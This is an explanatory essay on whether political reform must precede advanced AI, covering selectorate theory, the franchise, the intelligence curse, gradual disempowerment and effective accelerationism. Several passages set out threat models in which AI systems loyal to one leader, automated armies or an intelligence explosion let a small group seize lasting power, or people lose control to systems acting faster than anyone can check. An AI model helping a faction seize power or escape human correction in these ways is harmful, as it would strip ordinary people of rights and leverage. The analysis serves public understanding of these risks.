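# Must Political Reform Come Before Rapid Technological Change? AI, Concentrated Power and Civil Liberties

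## What the dispute is about

Some people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) argue that political reform must come before machines match human beings or merge with them. If the machines come first, they say, a government or a small group will gain control that nobody can later undo, and civil and political rights will erode. By political reform they mean changes to the laws and institutions that limit those in power: surveillance law, courts, oversight, elections, and control of the military and the police.

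Accelerationists take nearly the opposite view. They want technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible, because they believe that technology protects freedom when it advances quickly and spreads widely, and that holding it back creates an overbearing state. A third camp would build safeguards while the technology advances.

Advocates put the reform-first case in different ways, but it comes down to five steps.

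1. Technology changes who can coerce whom.
2. Present institutions assume that power needs many cooperating people.
3. AI or brain implants remove that need.
4. Whoever holds power at that moment can make it permanent.
5. So political reform must come first.

A person could accept the first four and still reject the fifth, and many in the third camp do roughly that.

### Machines that replace people, and people joined to machines

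"Closing the gap" between humans and machines can mean two separate developments. One is that machines come to do what people do. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all mental work; superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. The other is that people join themselves to machines through a brain–computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, stimulates it, or both.

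Replacing people with machines would make those people unnecessary to their rulers. A general with robot soldiers, for example, does not have to persuade human ones. A brain implant would leave rulers as dependent on people as before, but it might make cooperation easier to extract if officials could use it to read or alter what the wearer thinks or feels. Step 3 therefore contains two forecasts, and evidence for one does little to support the other.

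AGI may also be the wrong milestone to watch. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, concerns systems that beat top human experts at the skills needed to seize power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. In principle, a system could reach that level and still be poor at much of what people do for a living.

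### Which rights, and who might override them

Civil and political rights are the protections listed in the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a United Nations treaty. Article 17 forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, so police who read everyone's messages without legal grounds would breach it. Article 21 protects peaceful assembly, which a government would violate if it used cameras to identify and punish everyone at a lawful march. Article 25 gives every citizen the right to vote in genuine periodic elections, and a government violates it by striking its opponents' supporters off the register. The treaty allows some restrictions. A search under a proper warrant does not breach Article 17, and states may limit assemblies for reasons such as public safety. Much depends on what national law allows, which is why surveillance law and the courts matter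 so much to the reform-first view.

A right can also lose its value while it remains law. In *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar suggests that elections might continue, but AI progress might be so fast that voting every few years has little influence.

Power concentration means a small number of people gaining largely unchecked control over decisions that affect everyone. Some of it already exists. By Hadshar's figure, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define the extreme case more narrowly. AI must help one actor or a few to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the resulting order must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This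 last condition, which writers on the subject call lock-in, is also step 4 of the reform-first argument, and much serious harm would not meet it.

It matters who controls the AI. A state might use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to stifle dissent. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that a company that builds such agents might direct them to enforce some laws and ignore others to suit its business. A third possibility is a small group inside a government or company that no longer needs the consent of the rest of it. Safeguards against one of these can help another. Hadshar warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to try.

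In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) estimates that most of the risk of a tiny group gaining control of the future comes from heads of government. The leader could be an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Nonplus considers a company acting alone less dangerous because it would have to overcome its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

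### Russell and Orwell

The worry that science will strengthen those already in power is at least a century old. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1924) took a hopeful view of what science might do in *Daedalus or Science and the Future*. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) replied in *Icarus or The Future of Science* that long experience of statesmen and governments made him expect science to promote "the power of dominant groups" instead.

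Russell based his reasoning largely on changes in communication. Before the telegraph, a provincial governor or an ambassador settled most matters alone, because orders from the capital took too long to arrive. The telegraph and telephone let a central office give orders at once, and railways let it send troops if anyone disobeyed. Modern printing and advertising made one large newspaper far cheaper to produce than many small ones, so news became uniform. Russell thought the forms of democracy might survive these changes in western countries, since the people with military and economic power could usually get the votes they wanted by shaping schooling and the press.

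Russell also anticipated the brain-implant version of the argument. He supposed that physiologists would in time learn to control emotion, through the glands or by some other means. An oligarchy could then give rulers' children the temperament to command and workers' children the temperament to obey.

Russell did not conclude that reform must come first. His one solid hope was a world government, which he expected the victors of some struggle to impose by force and run cruelly until they felt secure and grew less tyrannical. This is awkward for the reform-first view, because it implies that permanent power eventually softens a regime. Hadshar considers much the same argument, that rulers who cannot lose power have less reason to torture dissidents, but does not find it compelling, since spite and fanaticism would remain and nobody could hold such rulers to their good behaviour. Russell himself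 was hardly confident, and ended by wondering whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable. Some of his nearer-term forecasts were wrong, including his suggestion that Parliament might lose control of the British army once a Labour government took office.

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the magazine *Tribune* in October 1945, George Orwell asked the narrower question of how hard the bomb is to make. He proposed that, with some exceptions, despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is costly or difficult to produce, like tanks, battleships and bombers, while ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple, like muskets, rifles and hand grenades. Orwell argued that the musket made the American and French revolutions possible, and that the atomic bomb, which only three or four countries could build, would leave two or three super-states ruling the world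 between them. He thought a cheap bomb might have ended the centralised police state, but might instead have plunged everyone back into barbarism.

Orwell feared that the new order would be very hard to upset. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) says he missed the possibility that a super-state might collapse. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with its nuclear arsenal intact, so owning the costliest kind of weapon did not keep that regime in place. Defenders of the reform-first view can reasonably reply that troops balked at storming the Russian parliament building during the attempted coup of August 1991, and that an automated army would rule out such a refusal.

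AI falls partly on each side of Orwell's rule. The means of building it resemble battleships because a few companies control most of them. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and run. Such a model is closer to a rifle, since copying it costs almost nothing and its maker cannot recall it, though running very large numbers of copies still takes a great many chips. Much of the dispute between accelerationists and their critics is about which of these facts will matter more.

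### How well the five steps hold up

Almost everyone agrees that technology changes who can coerce whom. Hadshar's examples are the printing press, which helped move power from the church to city merchants, and factory machines, which moved it from landowners to capitalists. Neither example shows which way AI will shift power. The most direct evidence comes from whether citizens have found it harder to oppose their governments since those governments bought AI surveillance.

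Step 2 rests mostly on history. Forethought observes that even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to ordinary times, arguing that economies and states have kept serving people only because they needed people to take part. On their account, people can lose influence without anyone seizing power. Firms and ministries replace people with machines because the machines are more competitive, and those that refuse are outcompeted. Hadshar says in an interview that checks and balances evolved over centuries for "human speeds" and may not carry over to AI workforces that act much faster.

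The forecast that AI will remove the need for people assumes that the machines will be good enough and that armies and governments will hand the work over to them. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the capabilities required were much more advanced than any that then existed, and that its scenarios of AI loyal to a single leader also required deployment in key institutions. Competition could speed up that deployment, though military caution could slow it. The relevant evidence on deployment is how much military and official work AI already does. For the other sense of the gap, it is what implants can read from a brain or change in it.

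The case for putting political reform first depends mostly on the risk that AI could make concentrated power permanent. Without that risk, a society that adopted advanced AI first could still repair its institutions afterwards, and the order would matter much less. Stead and Hobbs describe several ways AI might make such power permanent. A ruler with loyal AI systems would no longer depend on the generals and senior officials who have historically been able to challenge rulers. Ordinary people would lose the leverage that comes from their labour and military service. Death has ended many dictatorships, but Hadshar notes that a government run by AI could preserve a dead ruler's values. *Superintelligence and Law* adds that perfect enforcement could block reform, because people who set out to challenge a law might be punished before they could bring their challenge to court.

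Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes the fastest version of the concern about concentrated power. If AI systems begin improving AI systems in a rapid loop, known as an intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI may at some point decide what happens next for the whole world. The paper calls this speculative and allows that the project might hand power back.

Nobody has yet seen any of these mechanisms produce a regime that could not fall. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such an outcome has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Estimates of the danger differ a good deal. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho treats AGI concentrating the economy and breaking democratic institutions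 as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. Assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. That number comes from gut estimates and a simple model that also relies on gut estimates, so it probably should not change anyone's view very much.

Even if all this holds, step 5 does not follow without further argument. Forethought says that safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. A legislature that moved quickly could meet that deadline without anyone slowing AI down. *Liberty by Design* takes a similar position. It warns that leaders who automate the army and the executive without upgrading checks and balances will gain so much power that the public may never be free again, but it also predicts that a country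 that only regulates and slows AI will lose the race to China. *Building Political Superintelligence* goes further and proposes using AI to improve how people govern themselves. A 2024 paper on AGI and democracy from Harvard's Ash Center takes a stricter reform-first position, arguing that the public should choose its AI future consciously and together. It does not count it as democratic control when an AI company invites opinions on questions that the company has picked.

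Reform may also be too slow, or go wrong. Nick Land, in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, believes that society is losing its capacity to decide: "Doing anything, at this point, would take too long." If Land is right, nobody can act on the reform-first view, even if its premises are sound. Russell warned more modestly that reformers tend to imagine people like themselves administering the reform, when in practice it passes to the average official. Two bodies of evidence bear on step 5. One is the record of attempts to regulate technologies early, when, according to the Collingridge dilemma, a technology is easy to change but its effects are hard to foresee. The other concerns whether holding AI back would itself require an intrusive state.

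### AI at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, AI systems can carry out long, skilled tasks, especially in software, with little human direction. In August, Tolga Bilge and Andrea Miotti (2026), writing for the campaign group ControlAI in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, drew attention to an announcement by OpenAI, a leading AI developer, that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. "Critical" is the most dangerous rating in OpenAI's safety framework. Sixteen months earlier, Forethought had listed cyber offence among the skills useful for seizing power. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that he expects humanity to receive "almost unimaginable power" soon, and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its social and political systems are mature enough to wield it.

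## The case for reforming politics first

Amodei has a general doubt about whether political systems are mature enough, while reform-first writers have a more specific worry. They argue that rights have lasted partly because rulers need people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and staff ministries. A government that treats these people too badly loses revenue, soldiers or office. If machines did the same jobs, people would lose that protection, even if no law changed and nobody in government became crueller.

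Courts, elections and ordinary decency protect people, and so does rulers' need for them. The argument requires only that this need has provided much of the protection, and that the other safeguards have rarely had to work without it. Political scientists and economists worked out how rulers' need for people might protect them well before anyone applied the idea to AI.

### Whom a ruler has to keep happy

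Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow published in 2003, assumes that leaders want above all to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a real say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader cannot do without. *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, gives some typical sizes. Where voters elect a president directly, the selectorate is in effect all adults and the winning coalition is half of them. In a parliamentary system like Britain's, a quarter can be enough, since a leader needs half the voters in half the districts. A military junta depends on a small group of officers.

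Leaders reward their supporters with private goods, which only those supporters receive, and public goods, which benefit everyone. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. The ruler could give 100 generals $10 million each, which should buy a good deal of loyalty. But if the ruler needs the support of 10 million voters, the same money comes to $100 each, and is probably better spent on clean water or honest courts, which all of them can use. On this account, a democratic leader need not be any kinder than a dictator to provide public goods, because bribing half the country would be too expensive.

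Coalition size also affects how loyal supporters are to the leader. A challenger can offer the generals more money now but cannot credibly promise to keep them on after taking power. If the new ruler will pick 100 favourites from a million party members, a general who defects has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of being chosen. A voter who switches sides in a presidential election has about an even chance of belonging to the next president's coalition, and loses few private favours by switching. Saddam Hussein exploited this insecurity when he announced the discovery of a plot, which most people now think he invented. Guards led 68 supposed members from the room as he read out their names, and those who remained cheered him.

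Bueno de Mesquita and Smith include rights in their theory as part of what they call coordination goods, such as a free press, freedom of assembly and easy communication. These goods help people do business, which raises tax revenue, but they also help people organise a revolt. The government's revenue is *R* + *tNf*(*g*), where *t* is the tax rate, *N* the number of taxpayers, and *f*(*g*) what each of them produces when the government supplies an amount *g* of public goods. *R* is money that arrives whether or not citizens work, such as oil income or foreign aid. Closing newspapers reduces tax revenue, *tNf*(*g*), but not *R*. A ruler who lives mainly on oil income can therefore silence people and lose little revenue, unlike one who depends on taxes.

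AI could change this calculation in two ways. Income from automated industry would behave like *R*, since machines produce as much under censorship as without it. Automated armies and ministries would also reduce the number of officers and officials a ruler has to satisfy. But in a democracy, the size of the winning coalition depends on electoral rules, which automation does not change. Somebody would still have to abolish elections, rig them or find a way around them. According to selectorate theory, leaders already had a motive to do that before AI.

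The evidence fits this qualification fairly well. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, studied 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They measured five-year changes in an index of the freedoms that help people organise, which combined civil-liberties scores, radio ownership, general strikes and whether the government reported its tax revenue. They focused on countries where demonstrations, riots and similar unrest had been increasing. Where the winning coalition was smallest, extra oil or aid income worth 10% of GDP was associated with a fall in the index of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Where the coalition was large, the extra income made no significant difference.

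That is a modest effect, and the measures are rough. General strikes, for example, count both as a sign of freedom and as a sign of unrest. The theory also predicts that oil does no harm when the threat of revolt is receding, but the estimated effect of oil in small-coalition states was slightly larger in those years. This suggests that something besides fear of revolt links oil to fewer freedoms in such states.

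In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the theory within a single country. Districts where the president needed fewer supporters received more maize vouchers and road building, while those where he needed more received better access to health care and electricity. This pattern fits the theory if road building counts as a private benefit rather than a public good.

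### The vote as a concession

Selectorate theory explains how leaders treat the people they depend on, but it is less good at explaining why an elite would choose to depend on more people. In the nineteenth century, the rich controlled most Western states and had good reason to expect poorer voters to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich extended the vote because they feared revolution and had no other way to make a believable promise to share their wealth.

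In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor can revolt successfully only in some periods, perhaps because a bad harvest or a lost war has weakened the government. The elite could offer them money during such a period, but the poor know the payments will stop once the danger passes, so they would rather revolt now. Giving them the vote solves the problem, because it puts them in charge of future taxes. When the threat is frequent, the elite can keep power by continuing to pay, since everyone expects the pressure to return. They think this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state in the 1880s without full democracy, while Britain and France, where workers were less organised, extended the vote.

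The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which gave Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson that year's economics prize, offers a simpler, single-round version. People can put their assets to work in the open economy, where each unit earns *A*, or in an informal one, where it earns a smaller amount *B*. An elite in full control would seize everything earned in the open economy, so people use the informal one, where the elite can still take a share *θ*, leaving them (1 − *θ*)*B* per unit. A revolution always succeeds but destroys part of the economy, leaving a fraction *μ*. People therefore revolt if *μA* is greater than (1 − *θ*)*B*, and an elite that expects this extends the vote. If *A* is 10, *B* is 8 and *θ* is one half, people will revolt whenever more than 40% of the economy would survive.

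With the same numbers, if an automated army halved a revolt's chance of success and failed rebels ended up with nothing, a revolt would be worthwhile only if more than 80% of the economy survived it. The elite would be safe in many situations where it previously had to give way. In their 2006 book, Acemoglu and Robinson let the elite choose repression when it is cheap enough, so the cost of soldiers and police is an important part of their theory.

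Britain is the best case for those who would reform politics first. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first major reform of the vote, told Parliament in 1831 that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". This followed years of unrest, including the Luddite riots and the Swing riots of 1830. The reform of 1832 still left most people without a vote. Parliament showed little interest in going further during the calmer 1850s, but in 1867, after an economic slump and rioting in Hyde Park, it enlarged the electorate from 1.4 million to about 2.5 million.

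Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rival elite factions looking for new voters, and a middle-class push for power probably all played a part too, especially in votes for women. They describe the American evidence as more mixed. The effect of the vote on wealth is also less clear than their model suggests, since later work by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy's effects on inequality were ambiguous.

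Studies of many countries mostly support a link between unrest and democracy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites one by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, who recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and found that governments were more likely to extend the vote after upheavals nearby. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined about 60 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found the relevant kind of conflict over wealth in more than half. The main dissenter, Daniel Treisman, looked at 270 episodes since 1800. Popular mobilisation preceded at least three-quarters of them, but Treisman judged that only a third were deliberate concessions and that most of the rest happened because rulers made mistakes. The Academy replies that he defines mistakes extremely broadly. Even if Treisman is right, rulers made their mistakes while crowds were in the streets,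 and an automated police force might have protected them from the consequences.

The model helps the reform-first view most by showing how a temporary advantage can produce a permanent right. If AI is going to weaken ordinary people, then by this reasoning they should obtain something binding while they are still strong. However, Acemoglu and Robinson simply assume that an elite cannot take the vote back. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences defends the assumption by observing that parties and unions invest in a democracy once it exists, that the public has more control over the army than before, and that all 27 countries that counted as democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020. But comparing two dates hides any collapse in between, such as Germany's in 1933, and automation might undo the public's control over the army.

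### What rights are worth to a selfish ruler

An invented example shows in numbers how a ruler's self-interest could protect rights. Let *L* be the value of what people produce without secure rights. Suppose that secure rights raise output by 30%, because people study more, invest more and share information. The ruler taxes all output at 30%, and respecting rights costs the ruler 10, for running courts and tolerating critics. The extra tax is 30% of 30% of *L*, or 0.09*L*.

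| Labour output (*L*) | Extra tax from rights | Cost of respecting rights | Net gain to the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| 111 | about 10 | 10 | about 0 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 10 | −8.2 |

A purely selfish ruler respects rights while *L* is above about 111. If automation cuts *L* from 200 to 20, the same ruler does better by withdrawing those rights. Income from machines does not appear in the table. Even if it made the ruler a hundred times richer, so that a cost of 10 became trivial, the ruler would still have no financial reason to pay that cost.

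The example leaves out revolt, conscience, law and elections, and any of them could reverse the result. Suppose that denying rights raised the ruler's chance of being overthrown by five percentage points, and that the ruler valued staying in office at 200. The expected loss would be 10, so respecting rights would break even with *L* at zero. A ruler with scruples might accept a loss of 10 to respect rights. A judge might block the change, and voters could vote out whoever attempted it.

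The assumption that *L* collapses is also disputable. If AI made human workers more productive instead of replacing them, *L* might rise to 400 and the extra tax to 36, which would strengthen the ruler's interest in rights. Long-run figures show no sign of a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues reported in January 2025 that labour's share of American GDP had stayed at around 60% for over a century. Reform-first writers expect AI to break that pattern because it could eventually do both the old jobs and the new ones.

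### The intelligence curse and its relatives

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies this reasoning to AI by comparing it to oil. In political science, a rentier state is a country that lives on income from a resource instead of taxes on its citizens, and the resource curse is the tendency of such countries to serve their people badly. Drago and Laine think AGI will be more like oil than like the steam engine. It takes enormous capital to produce, a few companies and states will control it, and its owners will not need a productive population. Governments and companies would then stop investing in people, because doing so would no longer bring a return.

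Drago and Laine argue that even teaching, which people often name as a job that will survive because parents may always prefer a human, is at risk if the state no longer has a reason to pay for schools. They expect the curse from AI to be worse than the one from oil. Oil runs out, which gives even Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, and it still takes people to pump it, guard it and administer the proceeds. They suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies, which averaged 11.5% in rich countries in 2022. If that share climbs towards the share that Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%) gets from oil, the curse is probably taking hold.

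Competition with other states might push even a well-meaning government to neglect its citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* takes this point from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 study by MacInnes and colleagues of how competition between states shapes societies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield and the rest of society. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry forces, and power and wealth became more widely spread. States that organized themselves differently risked conquest. Drago and Laine fear that a country that spent its AI income on its citizens could similarly fall behind one that spent it on more AI.

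*Gradual Disempowerment* differs from *The Intelligence Curse* mainly in who loses. In *The Intelligence Curse*, someone at the top does well, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think rulers and owners could lose control too, as they hand more decisions to systems that work faster than anyone can check. They distinguish explicit influence, such as voting or boycotting a company, from the implicit influence people have because institutions cannot run without them. They argue that implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

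Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways AI could weaken citizens' influence over government. Taxes on AI profits would make the state less dependent on its citizens' prosperity. An automated security force would not refuse orders, and the government would not have to worry about offending soldiers' families. Law that AI systems drafted and interpreted could become too complicated for people to use to defend themselves. Elections might continue throughout, and citizens could even enjoy less crime and better services while they gradually lost the ability to change anything. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would resist in time, both for this reason and because losses in one area weaken resistance elsewhere. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money on persuading the public and lobbying the government.

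Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this account too mechanical. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, but according to Jedlička all of them make matters worse. Real societies argue, organise and fight back, and they may do so before the technology arrives because they expect it. Jedlička argues that the most serious disruptions may come from these reactions as well as from advanced AI. This is a fair criticism of any account in which society declines without resisting. It is a weaker objection to the reform-first view, which calls for people to organise early, while strikes and protests still work. But such reactions make the outcome much harder to predict, and a political fight over AI could produce repression as easily as reform.

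Ben Garfinkel (2021) gives a more historical version of the argument in *Is Democracy a Fad?* For most of recorded history, few states gave ordinary people much say, and widespread democracy is only a couple of centuries old. Garfinkel suspects that industrial conditions contributed a lot to its spread. If so, large-scale automation might end it. This argument does not depend on rulers behaving like investors or on AI resembling oil. It is also less specific, because the two centuries of democracy are a single episode in which many things besides the demand for labour changed.

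Laine's later essay *The technology of liberalism* focuses on the kinds of technology people build rather than on incentives. It distinguishes technologies that increase what their owners can achieve from those that help people keep a private sphere others cannot enter. Its main example of the protective kind is encryption, which lets a weak person keep information from a strong organisation. Laine fears that AI will by default add far more to the power to reshape the world than to the power to be left alone. Even a ruler with excellent intentions could then trample on people in pursuit of a better society. Laine mostly proposes building protective technology, a position closer to the third camp than to those who want political reform first.

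### Why the order matters

The claim that reform has to come first needs a further premise, which is lock-in. *The Intelligence Curse* raises the possibility that AI could leave today's power structures "permanent and frozen".

Some invented figures show why it matters whether a bad government is permanent or only long-lasting. Suppose that citizens who still have some leverage have a 30% chance in any decade of removing a bad government or forcing it to change. Their chance of succeeding at least once in fifty years is about 83%. If automation cut the chance to 10% a decade, they would have about a 41% chance of succeeding within fifty years and an 88% chance within two centuries. That would be a terrible loss for the generations who had to wait, but it would eventually end, whereas it would never end if automation cut the chance to zero.

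Lock-in would make mistakes much harder to correct if automation came before reform. A country that reforms first and does it badly can try again, because its rulers still need its people. But if it automates first and its rulers then refuse to reform, its people have little to bargain with. So even someone who thinks lock-in unlikely might want the reforms in place early, much as people insure a house before a fire. How much to give up for that protection is a separate question, and it depends on the harm a delay in AI would do.

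History also gives reason to expect that rulers will not hold this technology back. Acemoglu and Robinson blame the slow industrialisation of Russia and Austria-Hungary in the nineteenth century on elites who blocked innovations that threatened their position. Factories brought new wealth but also gave people more reason to revolt. AI that replaced soldiers and officials would offer rulers the wealth without that danger, so those most afraid of their own people might be the keenest to adopt it.

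The argument is weakest where it assumes that a ruler with an automated state would need no supporters. Such a ruler would probably still need some people, such as the engineers who maintain the systems and foreign suppliers of chips. In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition would be tiny, but its members could still remove the leader. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that leaders who depend on small coalitions are very secure once established but vulnerable when new, because their supporters do not yet know who will keep a place. This vulnerability would do little for the public, as one small group might replace another indefinitely. But it suggests that the years of transition, while a ruler is still deciding whom to drop, could be unusually unstable and might give outsiders an opening.

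### Norway, pensioners and slaves

Norway is the obvious objection to the claim that citizens lose their rights when their government does not depend on them for income. It has had enormous oil wealth for half a century, and its people are still among the freest in the world. Drago and Laine put its national investment fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each resident.

They answer that Norway had good institutions before it had oil. They quote Steinar Holden, an economist and former adviser to Norway's finance ministry, who points out that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with working courts, little corruption and an active press. They also cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Similarly, in the data from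 108 countries, oil was associated with fewer freedoms only where the winning coalition was small. On this reading, Norway's experience supports reforming a country's institutions before the money arrives.

But Norway is a weaker test than either side would like. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue, so most of the state's income still depends on people and ordinary businesses. Norwegian citizens also still staff the army, the police and the ministries. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a large flow of oil money, but no country has yet shown that they can survive when the state hardly needs its people.

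Researchers also disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) compared countries with their own past, using data going back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian. Many oil states that are dictatorships today were already dictatorships, or were colonies, before anyone found oil. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross's *The Big Oil Change* (2014) reanalyzed the same data and found that oil became an obstacle to democracy after the 1970s. In that decade, many governments in developing countries took control of oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies.

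If Andersen and Ross are right, a resource's effect depends on who receives the money. That matters for AI because most of its income currently goes to private companies. Some popular examples of the resource curse are also poor evidence for it. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the poverty of the Democratic Republic of Congo despite its $24 trillion in untapped minerals, but minerals still in the ground give a ruler no income, and decades of war explain much of the poverty.

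Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, offer a better comparison. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed most of the Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to share the wealth.

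This counts against the simplest version of the intelligence curse, because rulers who did not need their people's work looked after them anyway. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who gives in to a threat can change course later, and that AI would let states detect nearly all threats early. How well surveillance works is a separate empirical question. Oman's hospitals are also weak evidence about rights, because a ruler can buy off a population with good health care and still ban opposition parties. A rich automated state might well do the same.

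Pensioners raise a different difficulty, because they produce little that a government can tax, yet no democracy takes away their vote, and many spend heavily on them. So governments do not base each person's rights on that person's output. Elections explain part of this, since pensioners are numerous and turn out to vote. But pensioners also live among workers whom the government still needs. Those workers expect to retire themselves and would object if the state mistreated their parents. If nobody produced much that a government could tax, pensioners would still have their numbers at the ballot box but would lose these allies, and it is hard to say how much difference that would make.

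Enslaved people in the American South, by contrast, did work of great value to their owners and gained no rights from it. Even after abolition, landowners kept labour cheap by limiting workers' freedom to move, taking away their votes and using violence, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' summary of a 2008 paper by Acemoglu and Robinson. Where coercion works well enough, rights add little to output, and the 30% in the worked example shrinks towards zero. So being useful protects people only if they can also withhold their labour, by striking, leaving, refusing orders or rebelling. One small comfort is that a ruler with no use for people's work has no reason to force them to do it.

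The Southern case is also a problem for the reform-first view. Former slaves gained legal rights, but those who held the land and the guns made these rights worthless in practice. Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish the power people hold by law from the power they hold in fact, and argue that a group that loses the first will often invest in the second. If rights depend on leverage, a law that Parliament passes before AI arrives may not outlast the leverage that produced it. The stronger this dependence, the less legal reform alone can be expected to achieve. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept that institutional solutions alone will not be stable, so they would also build technology that keeps people economically useful.

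A defender of reforming politics first can answer that institutions have some strength of their own, as Norway suggests, and that the choice of reforms matters. A declaration of rights that relies on officials to obey it would be easy to ignore once machines had replaced them. Rules about who may command an automated army, and how many people must agree before it acts, would restore some of the dependence on other people that automation removes, but they would have to take effect before the army was deployed.

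## The case for accelerating

Accelerationists also fear a small group that no longer needs anyone else, but they think it would most likely arise from a government or company convincing the public that AI is too dangerous for ordinary people to have. If they are right, political reform that begins by restricting AI would help create the concentration of power that reformers want to prevent.

The best-known recent version of this position is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, announced it on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. The name effective accelerationism is a reply to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023),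 the transcript of an online conversation, Verdon recalls bonding with friends over their dislike of "those that seek to control our lives". He now runs Extropic, which designs AI chips.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue from physics that matter in a flow of energy tends to arrange itself to capture more of it. They say this tendency produced life and also intelligence, which helps living things find energy. They describe companies and states as larger organisms made of many people, and capitalism as a kind of intelligence that directs resources to whichever of these organisms is most useful to civilisation. They conclude that people should help this process along. Even if the physics is right, a tendency in nature is no reason to assist it. A commenter under the notes gave the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because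 her death would return her nutrients to the universe. Accelerationists' arguments about power do not depend on this theory.

### Giving everyone AI

In a July 2026 interview with the podcast Manifold, Verdon said the greatest danger was a wide gap in AI capability. He argued that a company or country with far better AI than its rivals could predict their actions and so control them. A government with the only powerful AI could work out how to persuade the public of anything, and democracy would become an illusion. Verdon therefore wants many people and organisations to have AI of roughly similar strength, and he regards open-weight models as an imperfect but useful way to achieve this.

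Verdon also thinks concentrated control is fragile, because anyone who takes over the centre controls everything. He considers Dario Amodei a good person, for example, but thinks someone less honest could take over Anthropic and inherit what it has built. Most writers who want political reform first would agree with that.

Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*, an interview from December 2024, discussed a "Second Amendment for AI", modelled on the American right to bear arms. By 2026 Verdon wanted two protections. One would extend freedom of speech to AI systems' writing, so that no authority could dictate what they may say. The other would protect private ownership of computing power, so that a government could not ban advanced chips for everyone but itself. He expects a smaller gap in computing power than there is now, not a supercomputer in every basement.

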